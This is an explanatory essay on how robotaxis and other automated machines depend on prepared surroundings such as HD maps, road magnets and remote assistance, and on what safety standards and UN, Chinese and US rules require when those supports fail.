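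The case for relying on prepared surroundings is that they remove hard problems the machine would otherwise have to solve. A lift in a closed shaft never has to detect a pedestrian, and an inspector can check the switch that confirms its doors are shut far more easily than they could check a neural network.

### Enveloping the world

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls preparing a machine's surroundings "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, a closed box, and factories have long arranged their floors around their robots. Floridi argued that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because the world increasingly suited machines of limited ability, not because the vehicles had become intelligent in the way people are.

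An HD map is an unusual way to prepare a machine's surroundings because it describes the street without changing it. The walls of a dishwasher stay where the manufacturer put them, but a road crew can change the street and make the map wrong without knowing the map exists.

Floridi also warned that people may end up adapting to the machines. He thought this was tolerable when little is at stake, or until someone finds a better design.

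Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, goes further and treats envelopment as a test of whether a machine is acceptable. Robbins argues that before people can build an envelope for a machine, they have to know its training data, possible inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries. Once they know these, they don't need to know how it reaches its decisions. One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and outputs only yes or no. A false yes may send an ambulance unnecessarily, and a false no leaves the caller no worse off than without the program.

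Robbins argues that if nobody can limit a machine's inputs, its outputs must be harmless. A Go program can safely receive any position on the board because all it can do is make a legal move, whereas a driverless car can encounter almost anything and can kill people. To envelop the car fully, a city would have to ban pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from its roads, fit the signs with transmitters and keep the car inside the prepared area. Robbins concludes that using a machine whose envelope is too hard to build would be unethical, and gives driverless cars as the example.

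That conclusion looks too strong now. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and human drivers also face unlimited inputs with lethal outputs. Robbins partly answers this objection when discussing an imagined hospital robot that decides which patients to treat first, arguing that the robot might do less harm than people but that proving this beforehand would be nearly impossible. For cars, much of the proof did come from putting them on public streets.

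Robbins's list should also include how the machine behaves outside its envelope. A company could publish all five existing items for its robotaxi without revealing what the car does when the remote staff stop answering.

The argument fits language-model agents better than it fits cars. Robbins's example of a machine with no clear boundaries is Amazon's Echo, a voice assistant that in 2018 mistook a couple's conversation for a series of commands and sent a recording to the husband's employee. An agent with access to email and payments has the same problem on a larger scale. Its developer can't list every input it might receive, but can limit its outputs, for instance by capping payments.

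### Magnets in the road

In 1991 the US Congress called for a prototype automated highway by 1997. In August 1997, a consortium of companies, universities and public agencies demonstrated one on about 12 km of Interstate 15 near San Diego.

Engineers had set small magnets in the road, about 1.2 metres apart down the middle of the lane. Sensors under each car measured the magnetic field, and a computer calculated how far the car was from the centre. Some magnets had their north pole facing up and others their south pole, in a pattern that encoded the bends ahead, as a map would. Eight Buicks drove in a line at motorway speed with nobody steering, using radar and radio to stay about 6.5 metres apart.

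The demonstration worked, and snow or glare would not have hidden the magnets. At the same event, a team from Carnegie Mellon University showed vehicles that drove with cameras and radar, without magnets. The programme lost its federal support soon afterwards, and magnetic guidance never spread beyond test sites and a few special uses, such as guiding buses. At that spacing, a single lane 1,000 km long needs about 830,000 magnets. Carmakers had little reason to fit sensors until road authorities installed magnets, which the authorities had little reason to do until cars could detect them. An HD map avoids this problem because one company can make it without asking the road authority and correct it without digging up the road.

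Magnets wouldn't have solved the problem of the rebuilt street either. If the crew moved the lanes by two metres and left the magnets in place, the cars would follow the old lanes.

### What goes wrong with prepared surroundings

Upkeep can never lapse, and it gets harder as the supports multiply. Suppose a car needs ten supports at once, each of which works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. All ten are working for

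0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0% of the time

so at least one is down for about 87 hours a year. Each supplier could truthfully advertise a very reliable product.

The second difficulty is that a robotaxi company doesn't control its surroundings. A railway owns its track and can close a line before changing it, but the streets, traffic lights and mobile network that a robotaxi uses belong to others, who have other priorities.

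Success also creates pressure to expand, and US regulators now plan for expansion from the start. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a process in which a manufacturer whose vehicles don't meet every federal standard can get an exemption with limited operating permissions, which the agency can widen later. Starting small is sensible, but the evidence from a small service may not hold for a large one. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked when its fleet was smaller, but they jammed San Francisco during the blackout.

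After the blackout, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, called for extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. One way to choose that size is to calculate when requests would arrive faster than they can be answered. In the earlier queue example, with its invented figures of 10 answers a minute and one request for every 50 minutes of driving, the queue grows once the fleet exceeds 10 × 50 = 500 cars.

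People also come to depend on the service. Smith and Matt Wansley want emergency plans to account for large numbers of people relying on automated vehicles, and a federal advisory committee recommended studying how a loss of driving skill would affect evacuations. If many households sell their cars because robotaxis work so well, a stoppage does more harm than it would have ten years earlier, even if the robotaxis have not changed.

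### Four conditions

Reliance seems defensible if the company declares the support, somebody maintains it, something detects its failure, and the machine then has a safe response.

| Support | Who maintains it | What reveals a failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift shaft and rails | Building owner | Door contacts, speed governor | Stop and grip the rails |
| Railway signals | Railway | Loss of current in the track | Stop at a red signal |
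| Landing beams | Airport or air traffic service | Monitors on the ground | Climb away |
| HD map | Robotaxi company, on streets it doesn't control | Comparison with the sensors, which can miss changes | Drive by the sensors or pull over |
| Remote assistance | Robotaxi company, over somebody else's network | No answer in time | Wait, perhaps in traffic |

The case in the bottom row fails the response condition, even when a company meets the other three. A train can wait safely at a red signal because the signals behind it stop the next train, but a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane has only its hazard lights to warn traffic behind it. In Wuhan, other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

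Waiting can still be right if it is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remote worker's confirmation lowers the risk of crossing a dark junction by 10 in a million, and that each minute spent standing in the lane adds a risk of 1 in a million. Then waiting is worthwhile only if

1 × minutes of waiting < 10

On an ordinary day, the car should ask because the answer comes in about a minute. With the 30-minute wait from the blackout example, asking adds three times as much risk as it removes, not counting the risk from delaying the fire engine stuck behind the car.

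A single car can't predict how long it will wait for an answer, but the company can estimate the wait from the number of requests in the queue. If the staff answer ten requests a minute, a new request takes ten minutes once 100 cars are ahead of it. At that point, the company should tell its cars to leave the traffic lane before asking. A parked car adds hardly any risk by waiting, even for hours, so this would help more than a modest increase in staff.

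### What standards and regulations ask for

Two industry standards address parts of this problem. One, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera that is working as designed. Developers following it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. A car that reads an outdated map correctly and follows it into the wrong lane is a good example of such a hazard.

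Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which calls for a safety case: a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics for the argument to address, including faults and departures from the operational design domain, but it sets no pass mark. Such an argument should cover lost communications and bad map data. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

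The new UN rules also rely on a safety case. Manufacturers must declare the operational design domain, and the system may be active only within it (Holzer, *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*). They must also show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules rely more on company audits, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

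The UN forum approved two texts on 24 June 2026. One is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets participating countries recognize one another's approvals, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains. UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027.

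The rules require some evidence of what happens when things fail. The draft guidance has a part on performance in failure situations, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes the working papers, reports a proposal to let assessors also test a system at the edge of its design domain or outside it. Another proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of fallback tests, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the number. Whether anyone tests a car with last year's map may therefore depend on the manufacturer's argument and how hard the assessor questions it.

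The gap is clearer for remote assistance, which the working group listed in spring 2026, along with connectivity, among the subjects the first version did not address. In October, the United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for how a system performs when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under its timetable, the group has until January 2029 to produce final drafts of the amendments.

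The draft rules also gave little guidance on where a car should stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper from the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, pointed out in April that a manufacturer would not have to report a car that completed its fallback in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place. Another provision forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, which might cover a car stopped in a junction.

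China's new mandatory standard is more specific about stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a driverless car that has to abandon its trip must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the final text kept the June draft's requirement that cars cope without communications or remote staff, the standard also directly addresses what happened in Wuhan.

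The United States has no federal performance standard for driving software, though NHTSA reported in July 2026 that it had begun work on one. Until a standard is in place, the agency relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Its exemption process applies only to vehicles that break an existing rule, such as those without a steering wheel. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance and road works, and is taking comments until July 2027. As a party to the UN agreement on global technical regulations, the United States is expected to start adopting the new regulation or explain why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

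### Proof for an earthquake

After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman told reporters that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Cummings wanted federal rules that guarantee backup for remote operations in a catastrophe.

An earthquake could cut the power, overload the mobile network, block streets and make the map wrong within a minute, just as ambulances need the roads. Extra remote staff would be little use if the cars couldn't connect to them. No company can stage such a disaster, so it would be hard to believe one that claimed to have proved its fleet would handle it properly.

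The company could more easily test a narrower claim, that each car can get out of the way by itself with no network, no staff and a map that may be wrong. It could show this in simulation and on a closed course. If all 829 Waymo cars that drove in the blackout area had needed to park at once, they would have taken up about 5.8 km of kerb, at 7 metres each. A city has that much kerb, though some of it would be full or under rubble, and a car on a bridge would have to finish crossing before it could park.

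Even a company with good reasons to rely on its map and staff for ordinary trips needs a car that can drive the last few hundred metres to a safe place without them. This is much easier than driving anywhere unaided, because the car can drive slowly and doesn't have to reach its destination.
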